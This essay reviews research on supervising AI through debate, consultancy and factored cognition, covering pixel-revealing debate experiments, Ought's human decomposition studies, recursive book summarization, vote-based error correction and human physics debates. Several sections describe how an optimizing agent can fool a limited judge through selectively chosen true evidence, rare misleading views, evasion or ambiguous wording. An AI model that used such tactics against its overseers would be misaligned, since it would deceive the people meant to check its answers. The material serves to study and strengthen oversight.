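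Any debate needs some evidence of this kind. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also built a website for a second game, which shows how a little hard evidence can support a lot of argument. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in ordinary language about which it is, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green above or below the spot. If they end up disagreeing about the color of a single point, one of them can reveal it and win, so declining to reveal it amounts to conceding the point. The researchers played this game only informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. In the digit experiment, the debaters reveal pixels but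 don't argue in words.

Kovařík and Carey turned the digit game into a mathematical model in which each argument reveals one true feature of the world. They left out lies because a debater would lose by telling one that its opponent could point out and the judge could check. Debaters could still mislead the judge using only true evidence. When the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

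For example, suppose that a claim is true only if three features are all present, each feature is present with probability one half, and each debater may reveal two. All three are present. The honest debater reveals two of them, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant features. The judge in the model then puts the claim at 50 percent, because it doesn't account for how the debaters chose the evidence. A shrewder judge would infer that the third feature is present, because the opponent could have won by showing that it was absent. The judge in the digit experiment had the same flaw, because it was trained on random pixels but then judged debates in which the debaters chose the pixels.

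### The 2026 remake

The comparison with random pixels also doesn't isolate the opponent's contribution. In debate, two well-informed programs choose the pixels, and that informed choice might have raised accuracy even without an adversary. A remake published in August 2026 added a comparison with consultancy, in which a single agent picks a class and reveals all the evidence for it.

The researchers divided each image into a grid of 36 cells, of which the judge sees four. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, few enough for a computer to score every one. The agents could therefore play exact minimax against a frozen judge, with each agent picking the move that leaves it best off if its opponent replies as well as possible. The agents also choose their own answers rather than being assigned an honest or dishonest side, and the proposer names whichever class it expects to do best with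 the judge. This lets the researchers measure how often the proposer names the true class (proposer accuracy) separately from judge accuracy.

The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles). Each set also had a "whitened" version, transformed so that all classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A simple linear classifier can do no better than chance on the whitened images, because only subtler patterns identify the class.

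The researchers also varied how hard the agents optimized, using an idea that Jessica Taylor had developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the idea with the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which might do so even if it caused a crash. A maximizer takes the action with the highest score, even when the score leaves out something important. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source.

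In the remake, the trusted source is a random choice of cells. Suppose that ten of the 58,905 possible views fool the judge completely. A maximizing consultant shows one of those ten every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent, or 589 views, shows one of them less than 2 percent of the time. If it picks from all 58,905 views, the evidence is entirely random, and the consultant names the class that the judge would favor on average over those views. This consultant is an ensemble in which many copies of the judge each see a different part of the picture and vote. Debate becomes the same ensemble when both debaters choose their cells at random.

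### Strong agents against a frozen judge

The table shows proposer accuracy (%) for consultancy and debate at full strength, with three reference points: a classifier that sees the whole image, the judge with one random view, and the ensemble.

| Images | Whole image | One random view | Ensemble | Consultancy | Debate, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
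| MNIST, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Consultancy became less accurate on all six sets as the consultant grew stronger, falling 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points from the ensemble's level, because the consultant got better at finding views that convinced the judge of something false. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly flat, and at full strength it beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

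An opponent protects the judge by limiting which false claims can succeed. A consultant can mislead the judge by finding one unusual view among 58,905. In the two-turn version of debate, the proposer reveals two cells, and the opponent then reveals one of the 561 possible pairs from the remaining 34. A false claim succeeds only if the judge still believes it after the opponent's most damaging reply.

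But debate hardly improved on the ensemble, which involves no opponent and no selection of evidence. With debaters at full strength, accuracy ended between 4.0 points below the ensemble's and 1.8 points above it. Even at the best strength setting, with both debaters equally strong, debate gained 2.9 points over the ensemble on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one on the other four sets. This makes the 2018 result look less impressive. On MNIST, averaging alone raised the accuracy of the remake's judge from 60.6 to 93.5 percent, while in 2018 debate with six pixels raised a similar judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The grids differ, so these figures are not strictly comparable.

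The researchers argue that good evidence could have made the judge far more accurate. They had a program pick the view that made the judge most confident in the whole-image classifier's answer, and the judge's accuracy came within 2.3 points of the classifier's on every set. But the program only looks for views that favor the classifier's answer, so a judge that could be convinced of any answer by some view would score just as well. I would therefore not read this result as proof that four cells contain the answer.

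Judge accuracy followed a different pattern from proposer accuracy. On five of the six sets, judge accuracy rose as the consultant got stronger, because the consultant showed the judge better evidence, and fell only near full strength. With each method at its best setting, consultancy gave higher judge accuracy than debate on four sets, partly because the opponent in a debate uses half the evidence to make the proposer's claim look bad, even when the claim is true.

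### Judges trained on the debates

A frozen judge trained on random cells doesn't fit the theory well, because the theory assumes a judge limited only in computing power. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the debates themselves. At each step, the agents play their best against the current judge, and training on the outcome then moves the judge toward the true label. Irving and colleagues had avoided this joint training because it needs true labels. For the same reason, it can't be used to supervise questions whose answers are unknown, but it shows how well each game works once the judge has adapted to how the agents play it.

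They tried three scoring rules for the opponent. Under the "critic" rule, the opponent defends no class and only tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's. Under the "early rival" rule, it names a class of its own right after the proposer does, and may name the same one. Under the "late rival" rule, it names its class after all four cells are visible. The researchers also tested whether it helped to show the judge the proposer's class, which the 2018 judge never saw. These are the results on MNIST, in percent:

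| Game | Judge accuracy, claim hidden | Proposer accuracy, claim hidden | Judge accuracy, claim shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.79 | 95.79 | 94.42 |
| Critic, 2 turns | 92.30 | 92.60 | 93.34 |
| Critic, 4 turns | 85.19 | 86.81 | 88.91 |
| Early rival, 2 turns | 58.41 | 93.80 | 94.02 |
| Early rival, 4 turns | 58.55 | 88.62 | 88.29 |
| Late rival, 2 turns | 87.83 | 88.08 | 94.07 |
| Late rival, 4 turns | 81.35 | 84.61 | 88.78 |

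Debate no longer had an advantage. With the claim hidden, the best debate judge reached 92.30 percent, compared with 95.79 percent for consultancy. With the claim shown, the best debate result came within half a point of consultancy but did not exceed it. On whitened FashionMNIST, proposer accuracy under the early-rival rule was 0.77 points higher than under consultancy. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, debate led by about one point, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

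The early-rival rule failed because the opponent does best to name the same class as the proposer when that class is strong. The difference between their scores is then zero whatever cells they reveal, so neither has any reason to show useful ones. The judge in effect saw random cells, and its accuracy fell to about 58 percent, while the proposer was still right 93.8 percent of the time in the two-turn game. Judge accuracy alone would have suggested that performance had collapsed. The late-rival rule fixes the problem by leaving the opponent's answer open until the cells have been revealed.

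In another variant, the researchers trained judges to say only whether the proposer's claim was correct, instead of naming the class themselves. Ten of the 13 proposers ended up at chance accuracy, about 10 percent, even though the judges' training error fell steadily. The judges probably learned to expect false claims. That prediction is accurate when nearly all the claims are false, but it gives the proposer no reason to tell the truth.

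### Was the opponent only a brake?

The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly limited how much the proposer could exploit the judge. On this reading, debate did well with the frozen judge because it kept the proposer away from rare misleading views. The complexity argument, that extra turns let a limited judge settle harder questions, would then explain little of debate's success.

The harm from stronger optimization evidently came from the judge's errors rather than the lack of an opponent. With the frozen judge, more search made consultancy worse, and reducing the consultant's optimization helped almost as much as adding an opponent. With trained judges, which had adapted to chosen evidence, stronger optimization stopped being harmful. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultants that searched 1,296 views reached 76.6 percent, against 73.6 percent for those that searched 324.

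One result seems to count against the brake reading, because the judges did use the adversarial structure when the claim was hidden. The researchers trained comparison judges that saw the selected cells in shuffled order, without knowing who had revealed which. Under the critic rule, these judges did 5.3 points worse in the two-turn game and 11.5 points worse in the four-turn game. But the researchers suspect that the original judges mainly used the extra information to work out which digit the proposer had claimed, and their advantage almost disappeared once the claim was visible. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) shows that a judge can be highly accurate without being given good reasons. It constructs a debate in which the judge classifies perfectly although no single feature it receives is informative about the class, because the combination of features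 encodes the class.

The comparison between trained judges was also less even than it looks. Because the judge changed at every step, the agents could no longer search all possible plays and had to sample 1,296 for each image. These samples covered 2.2 percent of the possible views in consultancy, but only 0.37 percent of the possible outcomes in two-turn debate and 0.09 percent of the possible sequences in four-turn debate. The researchers could not clearly explain why four turns did worse than two. The limited search is a plausible reason, since the two versions performed almost identically when the agents searched exhaustively against the frozen judge. It may also have lowered debate's accuracy relative to consultancy.

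A more basic problem is that these images barely test the complexity argument. The judge network reaches 99.2 percent accuracy on MNIST when it sees the whole image, so it has enough computing power to do the task alone and lacks only the information. The theory concerns a judge who has the information but can't work through it. Debaters also can't narrow the dispute as they do in the prime-counting game, because a single pixel is already the smallest possible piece of evidence. Kovařík and Carey expected debate to depend heavily on high-level claims that a debater can be held to later. The only such claim in the digit game was the liar's digit, and committing to it made a large difference.

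The researchers tried a minimal form of argument by letting the agents attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each cell they revealed. Any meaning the bits had would have to emerge in training. Accuracy barely changed, and the agents used the bits mostly to repeat the proposer's claim. The researchers suggest that debate may help more on tasks where the judge has too little computing power. Their results are good evidence that an opponent can hide a bad judge's flaws, but only weak evidence about whether debate can help a good judge decide questions it couldn't decide alone.

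The ensemble baseline may not work for other tasks either. Random pieces of a photograph usually hint at the right answer, but random lines from a book seldom answer a particular question about it. Outside image classification, there may therefore be no low-compute average for debate to beat.

### Search in place of learning

Both experiments tested the judge assumption. A lone optimizer badly exploited a judge with systematic errors, and adding an opponent prevented most of the damage. The 2018 experiment also bears on the honest-advantage assumption, since both sides had the same 10,000 trials per move and the honest side usually won. However, the honest debater never had to find the flaw in a long argument. The remake used exhaustive search, so it did not test how much computation honest debate requires.

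The 2018 debaters chose their moves by search, which bypasses the play assumption. Before every move, they queried the judge thousands of times on the same images used to measure the result. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of debaters that make no errors in generalizing to new images. A trained debater must choose moves based on what it learned from other examples, and it may never have discovered the best ones.

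In a related experiment, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026, *Decision-Relevant Predictions*) used reinforcement learning to train a network to reveal as few pixels of an MNIST digit as possible while still giving the judge everything relevant. The setup is adversarial, like debate, though the agents don't argue for rival labels. The network plays a series of agents, each of which sees the pixels its predecessor chose and proposes a new set. An agent earns more for a smaller set. It also gets a bonus if adding pixels to its predecessor's set changes the judge's decision, and a penalty if its successor does the same to its own set. Hudson and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, the final set omits nothing that would change the judge's decision.

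After 400 training steps, the network revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the judge named the digit correctly more than 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers then checked whether these sets of pixels had the property that the theorem guarantees. They added up to 32 pixels to each set, choosing the ones most likely to change the judge's decision. Only 40.7 percent of the sets passed, meaning that the decision held and also matched the judge's decision on the full image. Most of the network's answers therefore fell short of equilibrium, despite its high accuracy. Stricter training, with more challenges to each set and a penalty based on the most damaging one, raised the pass rate to 90.6 percent, but the sets grew from 31 pixels to 72. The results also depended on the judge, which Hudson and colleagues had hardened against misleading pixels. In tests on smaller images, leaving out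 that step cut the share of sets that survived a similar check from 77.5 to 33.5 percent.

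## Splitting hard questions among people and language models, 2018 to 2025

Christiano and colleagues chose tasks they already knew how to split, which left open whether anyone can split harder ones. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, began to study this in 2018. It studied factored cognition, which means solving a hard question by splitting it into small ones and giving each to someone who sees only that piece. Language models could not yet reason about open-ended questions, so Ought used people instead.

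Splitting a hard question into smaller ones can fail in two ways. The workers may get the small questions wrong, or nobody may find small questions whose answers settle the large one. Asking several workers the same small question can correct a careless mistake, but it doesn't improve a bad split.

### Reading comprehension in 90-second pieces

Ought's first tool was Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions. A participant opened a workspace that held one question and either answered it or wrote subquestions, which other participants then saw in their own workspaces. By mid-2018, people had tried Mosaic only informally, each working alone.

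Late that year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The sessions were too short for that, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It also suspected that the rush made the task harder than necessary, and came to prefer limits on how much text each person could read and write, such as 400 characters.

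To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants who had the full background and no time limit. The oracles directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether splitting works. This made the trees of subquestions manageable, but the results depended on the researchers' judgment about which branches were safe to skip.

Ought hesitated to draw conclusions. It wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and that the sessions had probably not reached the most difficult part of the problem.

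### Programming in ten-minute turns

In the relay experiments, which Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought in autumn 2018, programmers worked on a problem one after another instead of splitting it into a tree of smaller problems. Each spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and code, then passed the notes and code to a programmer who had not seen the puzzle before. One of the simpler puzzles is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

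By Ought's count at the end of the year, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total. They solved four problems.

The longest chain had 41 players. An early player introduced a mistake in one line of code, and it was still there at the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. On other problems the notes grew to ten pages, and some players spent their whole turn reading them. Players made the most progress when a predecessor had left them a task they could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

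Both kinds of failure occurred here. The faulty line was unreliable work that nobody checked, and the ten-page notes show that players could not find a good piece to hand on. Some groups began to mark the next steps clearly and write tests for parts of the program, but Ought found that people needed several turns to learn to help the next player instead of pushing ahead themselves.

Four solutions out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay groups spent an average of 70 minutes on each, so they could have solved most of the problems only if handing over the work had added almost no overhead. Ought had no comparison group of people working alone, and it noted that some participants could not have solved such puzzles under any conditions.

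### From doing the work to checking it

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them evaluate answers instead. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, participants don't need to rebuild them from small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with Sudoku. And evaluation yields a score that can train a model, whereas a demonstration only shows one good way to act. The practical reason was that splitting any interesting task produced an enormous tree of subtasks.

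In the new design, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it and each proposed an answer, but one of them was trying to mislead the judge. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who had to work out in the same way which reply was honest. At the last level, a judge had to choose without asking questions.

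These trees also grew too large. If every judge asks six questions, three levels of questioning create 258 further decisions. One real tree reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and its top-level question was still unanswered after more than two months. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the procedure similar to debate.

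Ought had hoped that players trying to win would discover good ways to question the experts. The players found some tactics, but these tended to work only for this game's rules and this type of text. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on strategies full time. Of all Ought's experiments, this one gave the clearest sign that splitting a question into parts is a distinct and scarce skill.

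The same update describes early attempts to have GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, split questions. The researchers trained it on human examples, such as estimating the number of cells in a tiny frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. On new estimation questions, its steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time. A second system split factual questions into parts, looked up each part on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly. Ought called this weak evidence that the approach was promising.

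### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, January 2020) reports Ought's most careful experiment with people. The experiment tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones when each person saw only one step of the argument.

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert built an argument for the claim, true or not, from subclaims and quotations supporting each one. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and rated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The claim passed only if every step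 passed.

Ought compared these two-level arguments with one-level arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, and with the main claim alone. It collected 2,722 judgments.

| | Bare claim | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to judge | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Average judgments per step | 18.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
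| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The judges could not guess the answers from the bare claims. Their median estimate was 50 percent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to pick one, they were right about 20 of 51. Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data, separately for each column, so that it accepted as many true claims as possible while more than 80 percent of accepted claims were true. The 55 percent in the table therefore reflects how much the scoring method inflates the results. The two-level arguments gained about 14 points over that, on a small sample. The second level added almost nothing measurable, and Ought found no significant difference between one level and two.

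Accuracy depended heavily on the scoring rule. Under the best rule for two-level arguments, a step failed if any judge rated it below about 23 percent. When Ought instead required the median rating to exceed 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent.

Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject true claims. If each valid step has an independent 81 percent chance of passing, an argument of 4.2 steps passes only about 42 percent of the time, which matches the share of true claims that the two-level version accepted. Deeper trees would need much more reliable judges.

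Asking more judges would not necessarily have helped, because the judges' errors were partly systematic and voting can't remove systematic errors. The judges disagreed widely, but for most steps their average rating was above 50 percent even when the claim was false.

Ought traced many of the errors to the arguments. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through his review, and no short quotation contained enough of it to correct the impression.

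Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges overlooked this gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show what was missing from the text.

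In both cases, each piece looked sound, but the way they were combined was flawed. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make their own claims and building larger trees with simpler steps. It hoped to show that five-level arguments could settle questions that two-level arguments could not. It also warned that its employees had written both the claims and the arguments, and had picked claims that suited two-level trees.

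### What small trees of people can show

Ought did not report such an experiment. Evans (2020) announced the January results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Wei Dai, another member, later asked whether this was the last update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and he had seen nothing newer.

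Some alignment researchers think the results were conclusive and predictable. They point to ordinary companies, which have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well and still do it badly. Engineers on a complex product have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be in the software. Ten people can design something that none of them could design alone, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would get nowhere. One account of the relay fits this view, describing how players kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle in a single turn.

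Defenders reply that the theory is about far larger trees. A hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. Copies of one model would also have no departmental politics, and developers would have to work out a good procedure for collaboration only once for all of them. At least one researcher had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. The forecast for one hard puzzle was about 1,500 ten-minute turns, more than 50 times as long as one person would take to solve it alone.

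The critics answer that real organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that nobody has given a reason to expect this trend to reverse at enormous sizes. They also doubt that good intentions are enough, because the messages passed furthest up a large tree may be the most persuasive, whether or not they are right.

Ought's leaders took neither side. Stuhlmüller, its chief executive, described the early experiments as small tests with people who already knew the research background, and thought larger ones were needed. Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, thought the two camps could trade real-world examples in "an endless and uninteresting game".

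Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Amplification needs only a small gain over a single copy in each round, so the relay should be compared with one programmer who has ten minutes, not one who has a free afternoon. Ought did not make that comparison. Its argument experiment did use the right kind of baseline. It compared judges who had an argument to assess with judges who had the same narrow view but no argument, and found that the argument helped modestly.

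Amplification cannot get past its first round without that gain, so appealing to enormous trees does not excuse a failure on this test. Passing it would still not make the method competitive, because developers can also train a model on whole tasks without splitting them. A method that takes at least six times as long on an SAT question needs some other advantage. The experiments with people were too small to refute the decomposition assumption, but they gave little reason to believe it.

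By late 2020, Ought had moved on to Elicit, a forecasting tool that it planned to automate step by step. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains the change mainly by cost. Ought's mission was to make good reasoning abundant, and "human work is too expensive" for that. Ought still listed factored cognition among the approaches that might let models exceed human performance, and still called it unproven.

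### Books summarized from the bottom up

Language models made it practical to split tasks into large trees of subtasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although the model could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued upward until one summary remained. A typical book had about 200 passages and three levels above them. The researchers also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level for some context.

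People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text it was written from, so nobody had to read the whole book. Training on whole books without this shortcut would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. This is close to amplification, since models helped people supervise a task too long for them to check alone. However, Wu and colleagues decided in advance how to split the task, and they did not distil the tree of summaries into a single model that reads a book and summarizes it directly.

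They tested the result on Goodreads' 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15 percent. People's summaries sometimes got the same scores but were significantly better on average.

Ratings were also significantly lower for whole books than for any separate summarizing task. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from one level of summaries to the next, as the 2018 error recurrence would predict. People judged each summary against the summaries below it, so they treated any mistakes in those as fact.

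The summaries often read like lists of events. The best summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* by a version of the model trained only to imitate human summaries went from Obama's expectation that politics would be brutal to a woman named Laura with breast cancer, then to American policy in the Middle East. Together, the sentences didn't show what the book was about, even if each one fairly summarized some passage.

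In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A more careful worker given the same passage might have made the same mistake, because the clarifying information was elsewhere in the chapter. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which small hints of growing love or resentment run through a whole book. Each hint is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost even though every chapter summary is good.

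More training at the top of the tree might have improved coherence in theory, but it was difficult in practice. Models trained on only the first group of passages and its combined summary did about as well as models trained on entire trees, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspected this was partly because each new model had to work from summaries unlike those it had trained on.

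In the book experiment, the model could summarize a short passage reasonably well, and people could check the summary with little effort. But cutting the text by length did not produce pieces that made sense on their own. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to choose better pieces, though they doubt this would recover a theme spread thinly over hundreds of pages.

### Repairing a split by hand

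Ought returned to factored cognition, using language models to do the work. By September 2022, when it announced *Ought will host a factored cognition "Lab Meeting"*, it was splitting up the task of assessing how strong a medical trial's evidence is. It was also building tools that let people inspect each step of a model's reasoning.

In 2023, Ought described a method it called iterated decomposition. A person writes a program that sends small questions to a language model, looks through the record for the step that went wrong, and fixes that step by splitting it further or giving the model more context. Ought reported that this method answered questions about scientific papers more accurately than versions that divided the task less finely.

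This is a practical answer to the failure of good strategies to emerge among its players in 2019. A skilled person breaks down a type of question once, and the model then reuses the pieces. But the person must recognize a wrong answer to repair the step behind it, so the method is hardest to apply to questions nobody can check.

### A million moves without an error

In 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin showed how reliable the small answers can become when the split is already known (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player has to move one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575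 moves.

In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a separate request for every move. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The model returned the next move and the new position, both of which went into the next request.

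The model got about one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, a full run would contain about 1,000 errors, and the chance of a run with no errors would be roughly 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The researchers therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

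1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Each one-vote increase in the lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by p / (1 − p), which is 999 for an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The next table shows the effect on a single move and on the whole run, at the model's actual error rate and at ten times that rate.

| Lead required | Error per move, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a perfect run | Error per move, starting from 1 in 100 | Chance of a perfect run |
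|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | 1 in 100 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 35% | 1 in 9,800 | about 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 996 billion | over 99.9% | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

The run finished without error. Most moves needed only three votes, so the solution took a little over three million usable answers. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method stays practical for much longer tasks.

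Small steps are essential to this. If one request had to cover 10,000 moves, the model would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so two correct answers would hardly ever appear in the same vote. Voting after each move catches a mistake before later moves depend on it.

The same arithmetic applies to a question tree. With two subquestions per question and 20 levels, the error bound is the error that each level adds times 2²⁰ − 1, which is also the number of moves in the puzzle. Voting that cut the added error from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion would reduce the bound from over 100 percent, which is meaningless, to about 0.1 percent.

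This approach depends on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had reduced this problem by discarding any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs of faulty reasoning. When they kept long answers and fixed the formatting errors, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than chance would predict.

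If the model had given the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on just one move, requiring a lead of three votes would have lowered the right answer's chance of winning from 40 percent to 23, and the whole run would have failed at that move about three times in four. Ought's judges tended to believe false claims, so on many steps they too were more likely to pick the wrong answer than the right one.

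Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for moves in the puzzle, which can be compared exactly, but two good summaries of a chapter almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model would make mistakes too.

The researchers split the task themselves rather than asking the model to do it. They decided in advance that each step would be one move, and they included the strategy in every prompt. They acknowledge this, distinguishing between executing a plan and having the insight to make one, and they leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly split this way.

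In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models do the splitting as well. Some agents proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest parts. They report promising results on the multiplication of large numbers. But people have known for centuries how to break multiplication into smaller problems, and the methods are common in the text that language models learn from.

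## Debates between people and the problem of obfuscated arguments, 2019 to 2026

While Ought was studying how people split questions, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI were studying whether an honest expert can reliably win a debate against a dishonest one when the judge doesn't know the subject. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compared the judge to someone who hires a physicist without knowing any physics. Paying for answers that look good to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong ones. If some set of rules makes honesty the winning strategy for human experts, developers could train AI systems under similar rules, but if no rules work for people, training will probably fail too.

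### Physics puzzles for non-physicists

In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer to a question and another defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little calculation. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried questions about texts, but preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

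At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen nothing, or had seen one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team switched to able, motivated judges. These judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but they weren't reliable either.

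The team then stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and aimed for judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading. It tried to reach this target by running debates, finding out how the dishonest side won, and changing the rules. Neither of its two write-ups gives a success rate, but they are useful as a record of what went wrong.

### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

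In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. One was asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, and responded by asking what "varying" meant and adding a new question. Others broke the problem down in a misleading way and made true statements within that framework, so the honest debater had to attack the whole framework.

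The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, each supporting a position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each could then object to parts of the other's argument, and the other could accept or challenge each objection. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

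Short messages made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together does not. When challenged, the dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the ice and air together to defend the claim that water spills over.

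To stop this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debater later attacked, so it can't adapt its answer. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater says that three are at most 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the range contains only one prime. The copy has to commit to one meaning, and the honest debater attacks whichever part that meaning makes false. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

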